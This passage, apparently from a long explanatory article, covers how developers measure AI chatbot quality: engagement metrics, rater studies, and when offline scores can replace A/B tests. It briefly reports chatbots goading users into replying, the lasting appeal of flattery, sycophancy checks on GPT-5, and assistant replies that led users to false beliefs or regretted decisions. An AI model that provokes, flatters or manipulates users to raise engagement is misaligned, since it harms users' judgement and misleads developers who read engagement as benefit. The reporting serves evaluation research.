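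| Signal that the reply should produce | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer from the user | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting replies likely to get any answer at all didn't improve them and seems to have made them more provocative. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was goading people into responding once more. If each percentage covers 200 replies, as the rounding suggests, the rise in controversial replies could be chance, but the fall when replies were selected for joyful answers is harder to explain that way. Raters judged which replies were better, so the study doesn't show whether real users minded the provocation.

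Chai's experiments did measure what users did next. Irvine and colleagues gave new users a chatbot that generated four candidate replies and sent the one a reward model scored highest. They tested three reward models for 30 days against the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
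| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, and the retry rates were too similar to help a developer choose among them. Each retention figure has a published margin of about 4.5 points, so the 18-point gap between the first and third rows is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps a reply that asks or provokes something can draw one more message without giving the user a reason to come back.

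Conversation length also depends on response speed. When Chai added one second of delay, conversations became 3.0% shorter, and two seconds made them 6.1% shorter.

Chai's star ratings also seem to have separated bad replies from acceptable ones better than acceptable replies from excellent ones. Users gave the maximum of four stars 84% of the time. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length, while models trained to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars increased it by 9% to 10%.

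### Long sessions and frequent sessions

Two measures of engagement can also rank the same users differently. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analyzed the complete chat logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that talked with over a million people between 2016 and 2019. The 10% of users with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average, and the 10% with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average.

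Brinkman and Grudin ask whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if people then stop coming back, but say they can't tell from their correlations. People may have stopped coming back because Zo remembered almost nothing between sessions, which would disappoint those who had confided in it. Some of the pattern may also be a statistical artifact. Someone whose only session was very long has a very high average session length, but this almost never happens to someone with 50 sessions, because the ordinary ones pull the average down. The users with the highest averages would therefore include many with few sessions even if long conversations put nobody off.

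The number and length of sessions did rise together across some groups. People who treated Zo as a friend averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges, compared with 3.3 sessions of 7.5 exchanges for those who mainly used its games and other built-in skills. But the two measures can also conflict, so a developer can't assume that a version with longer sessions will have more of them.

Zo's logs also show that people can be very engaged with a product they dislike. Trolls, who tried to make Zo say something offensive, averaged 72 exchanges, compared with 60 for people who just wanted to chat. In one six-day attack, more than 900 trolls sent almost 200,000 messages. Users who did little but curse at Zo were also more engaged than average. Including these people in a message count would have made Zo look more popular than it was.

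### Users who leave

Brinkman and Grudin left out the 26% of users who tried Zo only briefly, because they wanted to know what motivates people who stay. This suits their question, but a developer who leaves out such users when comparing versions can favor the version that drives more people away.

Depth has this weakness because it leaves out inactive users. In the earlier example of ten users, it fell when a new version attracted one more light user. It likewise rises when a version drives light users away and the regulars carry on as before, even though breadth falls.

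Reactions have the same problem, since a person who gives up after one bad reply may not press thumbs-down. In *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper about Microsoft's web products, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to handle missing users. For clicks or time spent, an analyst can enter zero for anyone who didn't appear. For ratings, where a missing value doesn't mean zero, the analyst has to use only the ratings that exist and assume that the same kinds of people are missing among the users of each version. That assumption fails when one version drives away more dissatisfied users than the other.

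### Novelty and short tests

People may use a new feature more at first because they are curious, which is called a novelty effect. The opposite is a primacy effect, where people use a feature more over time as they learn how to use it. A short test overrates a feature with a novelty effect and underrates one with a primacy effect.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment on Microsoft's news homepage that replaced a button for the email site Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly each day. Microsoft's analysts believe that people who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking the button because it no longer did what they expected. Microsoft stopped the test early. In another experiment, a bug showed users a blank page, and page views rose sharply because people kept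 reloading it.

A developer can measure how an effect changes by starting some users later than others. The numbers in this invented example are weekly messages per user.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| New version from week 1 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| New version from week 4 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

The lift from the new version falls from 6% in week 1 to 1.8% in week 4. In week 4, the last two groups have the same version at the same time of year and differ only in how long they have had it. Experience has therefore reduced use by 0.4 messages (11.6 − 11.2).

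Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the third group. It compares the gap between the first two groups at different times, and here it gives the same answer:

(11.2 − 11.0) − (10.6 − 10.0) = −0.4

The simpler method can mislead if the new version's advantage depends on the season. For example, if a homework assistant's new version helps mainly with exam preparation, its lead will shrink after exams even if users haven't tired of it.

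To measure effects that take months to appear, a developer can keep a long-term holdout, a small random group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved. If users vary as much as we assumed in the example of the slower model, comparing a holdout of 100,000 people with many millions of other users would measure the lift in breadth to within about 0.6 percentage points. However, people in the holdout miss real improvements, and the developer has to keep an old model running.

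A holdout would be especially useful after a series of launches. Multiplying the depth lifts of Meta's eight launches gives a total gain of about 74%, but each lift comes from a seven-day test, so the total is right only if every gain lasted. Nie and colleagues report that cumulative engagement grew, but caution that model updates weren't the only reason. Keeping one group on V7 throughout would have separated the effect of the updates from the effects of everything else that changed for all users.

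A longer test doesn't solve every problem. The appeal of flattery, for example, lasted throughout the three-week experiment on it.

### Conversations that people rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how users rated Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in conversations that might have harmed their judgement. They looked for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over a moral judgement, or let the assistant make a personal decision that should reflect the user's own values, such as by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

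For the ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a language model classified each one. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs-up than average, but ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Sharma and colleagues explain the difference by whether users were aware of the harm. Most people with false beliefs showed no sign of doubting them, whereas people who had sent a message they later regretted said things like "it wasn't me".

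The low ratings are partly built into the method, because the classifier uses expressed regret as one of its signs. The high ratings are also ambiguous, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and emotional conversations may end more warmly, which would raise their ratings through the ending bias that Meta found. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so it isn't just due to people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

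The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into these harmful behaviors. Choosing the replies the model scored highest made the behaviors neither much more nor much less common. The model's scores therefore didn't show the strong preference for such replies that users' ratings suggested, but choosing replies by those scores didn't correct for that preference either.

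Changes in the ratings over time are also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during 2025, but the people giving feedback may have changed. As assistants make fewer basic mistakes, for instance, fewer people have a reason to complain about those mistakes, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

### When behavior is better evidence

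A defender of behavioral measures can reply that these users got what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. Someone who asks for a ready-made message and is pleased with it may know what they want, and a developer who overrides that choice replaces the user's values with the company's.

This reply is strongest when people know what they chose and how it turned out. A programmer who accepts a suggestion and keeps the code after testing it gives better evidence than one who just presses Tab. Similarly, the shoppers who returned an unsuitable product gave the researchers better evidence by returning it than by rating it satisfactory a few minutes earlier. The reply is weaker for a heart at the end of a chat or a message sent in anger, and weaker still for advice whose results the user may never trace back to the assistant.

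A user may come back because yesterday's answer worked or because it didn't, and a count of return visits doesn't distinguish between the two. If the assistant fully resolves someone's question, that person may have no reason to return that week. A developer could learn more by checking what returning users ask, since a person who brings back the same problem probably didn't get it solved the first time.

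## When a rater score predicts an A/B result

Suppose a developer has found a live metric it trusts, such as the share of support requests that an assistant resolves for good. Measuring a change on that metric takes days or weeks, while an offline evaluation can take hours. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) asks when a team could skip the A/B test and still keep the risk of harming the live metric low. The answer comes from a more technical paper, which also shows how unequal judge errors can reverse a result. Schultzberg wrote about LLM judges, but most of the algebra requires only a score with a known margin of error, so it applies to human raters too.

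### Four claims about a score

A developer who says that an offline score is "validated" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What someone has to compare | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people on single outputs | Verdicts on the same replies or conversations | Readers' and participants' scores for the same dialogue correlated at 0.32 |
| The test ranks models as people do | Two rankings of whole models | Static benchmarks barely matched Copilot Arena's ranking |
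| The score explains outcomes user by user | Each user's score and the same user's behavior | New Meta AI users who sent more hearts were more likely to return |
| Changes in the score predict changes in the live metric | Offline gains and A/B results for many product changes | GitHub Copilot's benchmarks and its 20 candidates |

Only the last claim supports launching a change without an A/B test, because it is the only one about the effects of changes. Raters and users might agree that a new version has better grammar, but return visits won't rise if grammar doesn't affect whether users come back. A benchmark that correctly ranks a large model above a tiny one may still be useless for choosing between two system prompts for the same model.

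The last claim is called trial-level surrogacy. The term comes from medicine, where a surrogate is a quick measure, such as a blood test, used in place of a slow outcome, such as survival. Medical researchers learned that a measure can correlate with survival across patients without predicting whether a treatment prolongs life. In product work, each change is the equivalent of one clinical trial.

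### Explaining users and predicting changes

Schultzberg proves that the third and fourth claims can each hold without the other. In a simple example adapted from his proof, a developer scores how detailed an assistant's replies are and tests four changes, each in a different kind of conversation. In every test, the change affects how many messages a user sends only by making the assistant's replies to that user more detailed.

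| Kind of conversation | Gain in detail | Effect of each extra point of detail | Effect on messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Small talk | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Travel planning | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Quick facts | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each test, detail fully explains the change's effect on users. Across the tests, though, a gain of one or two points in detail is as likely to be followed by fewer messages as by more. A developer who knows only the gain in detail therefore can't predict whether the next change will add or lose messages.

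For the opposite case, suppose every change to the assistant raises users' average rating and their average weekly messages by the same amount. Each user's rating depends mostly on mood, and their number of messages mostly on workload. Among users who gave the same rating, those with the new version still send more messages, so individual ratings don't explain the effect. But the developer can still predict the effect on messages exactly from the average gain in ratings.

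This second case is encouraging for rater studies. Testing the third claim requires matching a rater's score to a user's later behavior, which researchers usually can't do because raters usually aren't the product's users. They can test the fourth claim without that match.

The two claims may still go together in practice. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examines 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando and 69 metrics that might serve as proxies for a slow business outcome. Metrics more closely related to the outcome among individual customers also tended to be those whose experimental effects better tracked the effects on the outcome (rank correlation 0.65). A link among users is therefore a reason to try a proxy, but it is not enough to justify a launch.

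### How noise hides a relationship

To test for trial-level surrogacy, a developer needs a log of past changes with an offline gain and a live effect for each. Both numbers contain chance error:

observed offline gain = true offline gain + error

observed live effect = true live effect + error

If the two errors are unrelated, they widen the spread of each measurement but don't affect the covariance, which measures how far the two move together. A correlation divides the covariance by the spreads, so it shrinks. For the squared correlation, the share of the variation in live effects that a straight line can explain, the result is

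observed value = true value × offline reliability × live reliability

where

reliability = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented log of 200 changes to a support assistant. The offline score is the percentage of sampled replies that a judge marks as correctly resolving the request. The live metric is the percentage of requests resolved without a handover to a person or a repeat contact within seven days.

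| | Offline gain | Live effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average, in percentage points | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Standard error of one measurement | 1 | 0.3 |
| Reliability | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.3²) = 0.5 |

The true squared correlation is 0.6, but noise lowers the value measured from the log to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that didn't allow for noise might give up on a useful score.

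The developer can undo the damage because every study reports its standard error. Squaring the standard errors gives the error variances, and subtracting their averages from the observed variances leaves 5 − 1 = 4 for the offline gains and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 for the live effects. The covariance, 0.465, needs no correction. The squared correlation is

before: 0.465² ÷ (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

after: 0.465² ÷ (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

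The correction is about right on average, but individual estimates are imprecise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true value of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53. A typical corrected estimate was still off by 0.17.

Noise could explain GitHub Copilot's weak results. Its squared correlation of 0.24 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.49, which is too low to be significant with so few experiments. Noise in the A/B tests can't explain Meta's weak results, because the published intervals imply that chance error accounts for only about 4% of the variation in depth lifts across the eight launches of its character models. Correcting for that error would leave the correlation between depth lift and the win rate on user traffic at about 0.1.

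If raters make random mistakes equally often in every study, the correlation between their scores and live effects doesn't change. But if they get 10% of pairs wrong in half the studies and 30% in the other half, a squared correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.54. Subtracting sampling error doesn't reverse this drop, so a developer should keep the quality of its raters consistent across studies.

### Choosing among several proxies

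When both measurements come from the same users, their errors are correlated, so the covariance needs correcting too. This applies more to user signals, such as thumbs-ups used as a proxy for retention, than to raters who judge separate prompts. Provenzano found that this correction can make it harder to pick the best proxy.

In his example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and proxy B has 0.8. Shared errors add 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, so a developer observes 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the shared errors gives the right values but narrows A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2. The uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same, so ranking the two proxies as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected ranking put 82% of pairs in the right order, while the most thorough correction put 64%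 in the right order.

For a typical proxy, Zalando's log of 262 experiments also provided only about as much information as ten equally informative experiments, because a few with unusually large effects dominated the estimates. The reliability of the slow outcome was only 0.10, so even a perfect offline score would have a squared correlation with it of at most 0.10 if their errors were unrelated.

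### Ship, test or kill

Once a developer has the corrected figures, it can estimate the risk of a new change from its offline gain, x. In the running case, the covariance c is 0.465, and the variance of observed offline gains, A, is 5. If the effects follow a bell curve, then

expected live effect = 0.05 + (c ÷ A) × (x − 0.5)

remaining variance v = 0.09 − c² ÷ A = 0.0468

risk = Φ(−expected live effect ÷ √v)

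Past changes had an average live effect of 0.05 and an average offline gain of 0.5. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and the risk is the chance that the true live effect is zero or negative.

For an offline gain of 2 points, the expected live effect is 0.05 + 0.093 × 1.5 = 0.19 points. Dividing this by √v (0.216) gives 0.88, which corresponds to a risk of about 19%. For a gain of 4 points, the expected effect is 0.375 points and the risk is about 4%.

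The developer sets a limit on the risk, say 10%, and applies a rule:

- Ship the change without an A/B test if the risk is at most 10%.
- Kill it if the chance of a positive live effect is at most 10%.
- Run an A/B test otherwise.

Solving the formula for the offline gain at which the risk equals the limit gives

shipping threshold = 0.5 + (1.28 × √v − 0.05) × A ÷ c = 2.94 points

where 1.28 is the point on the bell curve with 10% of cases above it. The threshold for killing a change is −3.02 points. The change that gained 4 points can therefore launch, and the one that gained 2 needs an A/B test.

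Most changes fall between the thresholds, even when the score is a good predictor. Schultzberg calculates how often a team would reach each decision with a 10% limit.

| True squared correlation | Gain needed to ship | Ship | Kill | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

A more precise offline evaluation lowers the threshold. With a squared correlation of 0.6, the threshold is 2.36 points when the standard error is 0.5 and 5.18 points when it is 2. If the score were a win rate from independent side-by-side comparisons, a standard error of 0.5 would correspond to 10,000 comparisons, a standard error of 2 to 625, and the running example to 2,500.

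The risk also depends on how good the team's ideas usually are. If past changes had lowered the live metric by 0.1 points on average instead of raising it by 0.05, with everything else the same, the risk would be 43% for a gain of 2 points and 15% for a gain of 4 points. So a team can't use another team's threshold, even for the same score. A poor track record isn't unusual. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result.

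The 10% limit applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Changes further above it are safer, so only about 5% of all shipped changes would have no benefit. That margin disappears if developers keep adjusting each change until it just passes. The rule also depends only on whether the live effect is positive, so a tiny loss counts the same as a large one, and losses on other metrics don't count.

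A real team has to estimate these figures from its own log, which adds error. In simulations that set a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes with no benefit, that share exceeded the limit for 20% of logs with 100 past changes, 13% with 200, and 6% with 400.

### When the assumptions fail

Schultzberg also broke the assumptions one at a time in simulated logs of 200 changes, with a 10% limit.

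| What differs from the assumptions | True squared correlation | Average estimate | Shipped changes with no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Reported standard errors are 20% too small | 0.60 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Offline and live errors correlate at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 10% |
| Offline and live errors correlate at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 12% |
| One change in five follows a weaker relationship | 0.33 | 0.34 | 26% |

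**The standard errors are correct.** They will be too small if a developer treats a thousand votes from ten raters as a thousand independent opinions. The mistake in the table is safe because it makes the score look worse than it is, so the team runs more A/B tests than it needs. Standard errors that are too large would make the score look better than it is, and the team would run too few tests.

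The assumption that the offline and live errors are unrelated is plausible when raters judge a fixed set of prompts and the live metric comes from users. It fails if raters judge conversations from the A/B test, because a group that happened to get easy requests will score well on both measures.

**Effects follow a bell curve, and each extra point of score adds the same benefit.** Moderately skewed effects, or more extreme ones than a bell curve allows, did little harm in the simulations. The mixture in the last row did much more harm. The estimated correlation was almost exactly right, but 26% of shipped changes had no benefit, because the average relationship between score and effect is a poor guide to the risk of a change from the group where that relationship is weaker. The benefit of an extra point can also vary within one kind of change. Users may not notice a small improvement, and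 once replies are good enough, further improvement may not matter to them.

**Raters are equally accurate on both versions.** Otherwise the offline gain may have the wrong sign.

The strongest assumption is that **the next change resembles the past ones**. A log of prompt edits, for example, is little help in judging a new voice mode. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* makes the same point about replacing test participants with language models, where the evidence gets weaker the more a new change differs from earlier ones.

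Combining different kinds of change can even create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose small prompt edits average −3 on both measures and model upgrades average +3, and within each group the measures have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The squared correlation across the combined log is 0.81, even though the rater score doesn't predict which prompt edits will do better with users. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that offline and live results at Meta agreed more strongly when the two models differed in capability tier.

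**The noise correction can fail badly if the log leaves out changes that did poorly offline.** Most companies screen out such changes before any A/B test. Suppose the true variance of offline gains is 1, the error variance is 0.5, and the log contains only changes with above-average scores. Screening cuts the observed variance from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.05, a twentieth of the true value. In Schultzberg's example, where the true squared correlation is 0.6, the formula then gives about 2.4, which is impossible because a squared correlation can't exceed 1. The standard fix lowers the estimate to 1, which wrongly implies a perfect correlation. A developer who knows the cutoff can correct for the screening with a different method.

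*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a study of a real assistant, has both of the last two problems. It compared ten versions of a support assistant at the digital bank Nubank with the same basic version. Versions that failed fewer offline checks by an LLM judge also did better on a customer survey sent right after the conversation. The two versions with the largest offline improvements, 20 to 25 points, gained 37 points on the survey. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that offline improvements will carry over to live use.

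But the basic version could only look up help articles or pass customers to a person, while later ones could track and replace a missing bank card. Much of the correlation may come from this difference in abilities, and it is less useful for comparing two similar versions. The team had also used the offline scores to exclude unpromising versions. The results support using the checks to find large improvements, which is easier than using them instead of A/B tests to detect small ones.

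### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a US website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly assigned visitors. He started with 4,873 tests and removed those that had too few views or came from a period when the randomization was faulty. He kept one pair of headlines from each of the remaining 183 tests.

GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 for how clearly it described what readers would get. The live metric was the share of visitors who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks.

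Even after correction, the squared correlation was only 0.023. If we treat the 183 pairs as a simple random sample, a rough 95% interval extends up to about 0.1, so a strong relationship is unlikely. Under the rule, a headline could have shipped untested only if its score rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore sent every change to an A/B test, as it should when a score predicts little.

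The judge and the visitors were probably responding to different things. A headline that gives away the point of an article is clear but leaves less reason to click. A judge asked which headline people would click might have predicted better. The pairs also mixed ten kinds of edit, such as adding or dropping a particular feature, and the 9 to 27 pairs of each kind are too few to tell whether the score works for any of them.

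Headlines are a limited model for assistants. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on headline experiments, explains that Upworthy's visitors saw only the headline, sometimes with an image, and clicked to reach the article. Clicks therefore measure what visitors expected from the article, not whether they liked it. Choosing a headline also involves no conversation, no wait for a reply and no advice to act on. The closest thing in an assistant is a teaser at the end of a reply, like the ones OpenAI reduced in ChatGPT. The result shows that a precise score can be a poor guide to behavior, but the 0.023 figure is not evidence of how well rater scores predict return visits to an assistant, and no human panel rated the headlines.

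### How a rule in use hides its failures

Once a team follows the rule, it sees live results only for the changes it A/B tests. In the running example, these are the changes with offline gains between −3.02 and 2.94 points. If changes with high scores stop helping users, the team will have no data showing it.

Trouble is also most likely when scores are high, as Meta's V12 showed. A team that skipped the A/B test because of V12's record win rate would have launched it to everyone.

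Schultzberg simulated a similar failure with 150 proposed changes per round. From the seventh round on, raising the true offline gain beyond 2 points made the live effect slightly worse. The simulated team kept shipping about 19 changes per round without an A/B test. About 31% of these had no benefit or did harm, three times the promised limit. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs, because most of the changes in those tests behaved as before.

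The remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes that the team would otherwise ship untested. These tests, called audits, have to be chosen at random because a team that audits only the changes it has doubts about will learn only about those. An audit doesn't have to delay a launch, since the team can run it with a small holdout.

The team then compares the audited changes with the forecast. In the running case, shipped changes should raise the live metric by 0.38 points on average. Ten audits would measure that average with a standard error of about 0.12 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from zero. When the simulated team audited 40% of its shipped changes, it detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically three and a half rounds after the failure began. The team also needs to audit some of the changes it rejects.

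Three and a half rounds of these audits take about 27 A/B tests, which is manageable for a team that ships 19 small changes per round. Meta launched eight versions of its character models in about nine months. At that pace, it would need about two and a half years to collect 27 audits, even if it audited every launch. A developer with so few launches saves no tests by using the rule and should A/B test each launch.

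## Methods for connecting rater studies to live results

The ship, test or kill rule requires a log of past changes with an offline score and a live result for each. Li and colleagues assembled such a log at Meta. It covers 489 contrasts from 27 experiments, each contrast comparing two versions of the assistant in the same A/B test. A program produced the offline scores, but a developer could audit a panel of raters in the same way.

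### How Meta built its offline score

The team had an LLM judge score user messages in logged conversations on whether the next reply could change the user's progress and whether a weak and a strong assistant would probably answer differently. A request that depends on an earlier detail scores high, for example, while a greeting scores low. The team cut each conversation at a high-scoring message, discarded the original reply and had every version write its own. This produced the fixed set of 4,832 cases.

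The team then scored each reply with a classifier they had trained on logged conversations to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours. The raw score for a contrast between two versions is the difference between their average scores.

The A/B tests measured a different outcome, engagement over seven days, so the last step, calibration, turns the raw score into a predicted live effect. The prediction is a weighted sum of four features, with weights estimated from earlier experiments. One feature is the raw score. Another is a label for whether one version belongs to a higher capability tier than the other, which the team knows before any test. The other two seem to be formatting and reply length, though Li and colleagues don't list them explicitly.

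### What the audit found

The prediction counts as a call if its interval excludes zero. A call is correct if the live result is significant in the same direction. Precision is the share of calls that are correct, and recall is the share of significant live results that the score called correctly. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (calls + significant live results)

The main test used 113 contrasts from eight experiments that ran after the team had frozen the method, and 68 of these contrasts had a significant live result. The calibrated score yielded 75 predictions, of which 58 were correct and 17 were for contrasts without a significant live result, giving an F1 of 81.1%. The raw score yielded 72 predictions, but only 24 were correct and 31 were in the wrong direction.

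| Contrasts | Number | F1, raw score | Wrong direction, raw score | F1, calibrated | Wrong direction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 31 | 81.1% | 0 |
| Different capability tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 31 | 97.1% | 0 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 0 | 66.7% | 0 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from contrasts between tiers. Within a tier, calibration added 3.7 points, with a range of 0 to 11.1 when Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, so it may have added nothing. Meta mostly uses the score within a tier, to choose which training checkpoints and system prompts to A/B test. The score was still somewhat useful there, since 25 of its 42 calls were correct and none pointed in the wrong direction.

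An earlier batch of 90 contrasts, also from after the freeze, included 22 between tiers. In all 22, the raw score favored the version that users engaged with less. The calibrated score got all 22 right, but without the tier label it got them all wrong.

Those 22 contrasts may amount to only five independent observations. The batch's five experiments compared 11, 8, 3, 3 and 2 versions, which gives 55, 28, 3, 3 and 1 pairwise contrasts. The raw score had the wrong direction in 10, 7, 2, 2 and 1 of them, always one fewer than the number of versions. We would see this pattern if each experiment included a single version from another tier and the raw score ranked it wrongly against every other version in the experiment.

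The classifier did help on 84 contrasts from four earlier experiments, where adding it to the tier label raised F1 from 48.2% to 77.7%. The classifier alone reached 63.9%, and the full calibrated score reached 87.3%.

Li and colleagues computed every prediction before users saw the versions, so the live results couldn't have influenced the predictions. But they planned the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes, so they could have chosen, even unintentionally, the measure that made a score look best. Changing the confidence level that defines a significant live result made little difference on 286 earlier contrasts, where F1 stayed between 81.3% and 82.9%.

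### Would raters have done better?

The audit can't settle this. It compares the calibrated score with five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, which Li and colleagues describe as a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checkers. They mention no human panel. On 157 contrasts from seven experiments, the calibrated score had an F1 of 72.4%, while the other five ranged from 0% to 46.7%. The uncalibrated classifier's F1 was only 8.3 points above the best of the five, a difference that could be due to chance. The five might also have scored higher if the team had calibrated them on past A/B tests.

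To audit raters, a developer could treat them as having picked a winner whenever the confidence interval around a win rate excludes 50%, then calculate F1 as Meta did. Meta's method of choosing cases may also save money by reducing the number that raters need to judge. In a side study of 130 contrasts, which used a slightly more lenient F1, the score was 66% with the 100 highest-ranked cases and 32% with 100 random ones. With 1,000 cases, the advantage was only 3 points. Meta tested this with the classifier, so the benefit for raters is a reasonable guess.

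Li and colleagues recommend looking for faults in a fixed order: first whether a six-hour return is a good proxy for engagement, then whether the classifier responds to real differences between versions, and only then the test cases and the calibration. They argue that calibration can't repair a faulty classifier. Their own results complicate this, since the tier label reversed the classifier's errors between tiers. It worked because the label added information the classifier lacked, and it may not work for a new kind of difference between versions.

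### Judging the replies that users received

An audit shows how often an offline score fails but reveals little about why. Spotify recommends running the offline judge again on data from the A/B test. Suppose an LLM judge scored a new version higher on a fixed set of prompts, but users didn't prefer it. The developer samples live replies from both groups and has the same judge score them. If the new version no longer scores higher, the fixed prompts probably misrepresented live use. If it still scores higher, the replies improved by the judge's standard, but the live metric didn't improve.

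In Spotify's example, a judge flags recommendations that could damage users' trust. After the team fixes the problem, the judge can confirm that there are fewer such recommendations, but only an A/B test can show whether users who receive better recommendations stay more engaged.

Human raters can do the same job on a smaller sample. In an A/B test, each user has only one version, so the two versions' replies answer different messages. To compare replies side by side, the developer has to run the other version on the same message. OpenAI used live replies in a related way when it checked early A/B tests of GPT-5 for sycophancy.

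A judge also can't detect harm it isn't set up to check for. Spotify teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics, such as crash rates and retention. No offline evaluation had flagged those problems.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly check of LLM judges against human raters at Netflix. The judges approve short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, at least three raters labeled each of about 300 explanations, and the team compared the judges and the individual raters with the majority label. A judge passes if its agreement with the majority label is no more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. For example, if three raters match the majority 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is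 5 points and the limit is 80%. The limit falls in weeks when the raters' scores vary more. This is fair to the judge if the explanations were harder, but it also makes the check easier to pass when one rater is careless.

Kong and colleagues call high agreement between judges and people "necessary" but not "sufficient" for explanations to benefit users. They tested the explanations for five weeks on tens of millions of members. Members' viewing of titles new to them rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which they found something to play rose by 0.3%. The control group saw no explanations, so the test shows that explanations helped, but not that the judges' checks made them more helpful or that agreement is necessary. A third group with unchecked explanations would have tested both points, but might have shown some members bad ones.

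### Simulated users

Simulated users, like the language model that played the user in CollabLLM's training, let a developer test whole conversations without exposing anyone to an untested version. Li and colleagues used a simulated user to continue their test conversations. With 1,000 cases, F1 rose from 68.2% without continuation to 81.9% after three added turns, then fell to 76.2% after eight. But they identified the best number of turns from the same experiments that produced these scores. On a broader set of 218 contrasts, three turns added 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to +23.7.

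*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with real people. First, 107 crowd workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants about a math problem or a document that the worker had chosen. The workers rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks, and an LLM judge rated the assistants. In some runs, the simulator also had a profile of the original worker, covering habits such as message length and how the worker responded to suggestions.

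The main comparison used 27 averages per task, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. The table shows rank correlations with the workers' ratings, using the best type of profile for each task.

| Comparison | Math tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 averages, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 27 averages, with profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants, with profile | 0.88 | 0.37 |
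| Single conversations, with profile | 0.36 | 0.33 |

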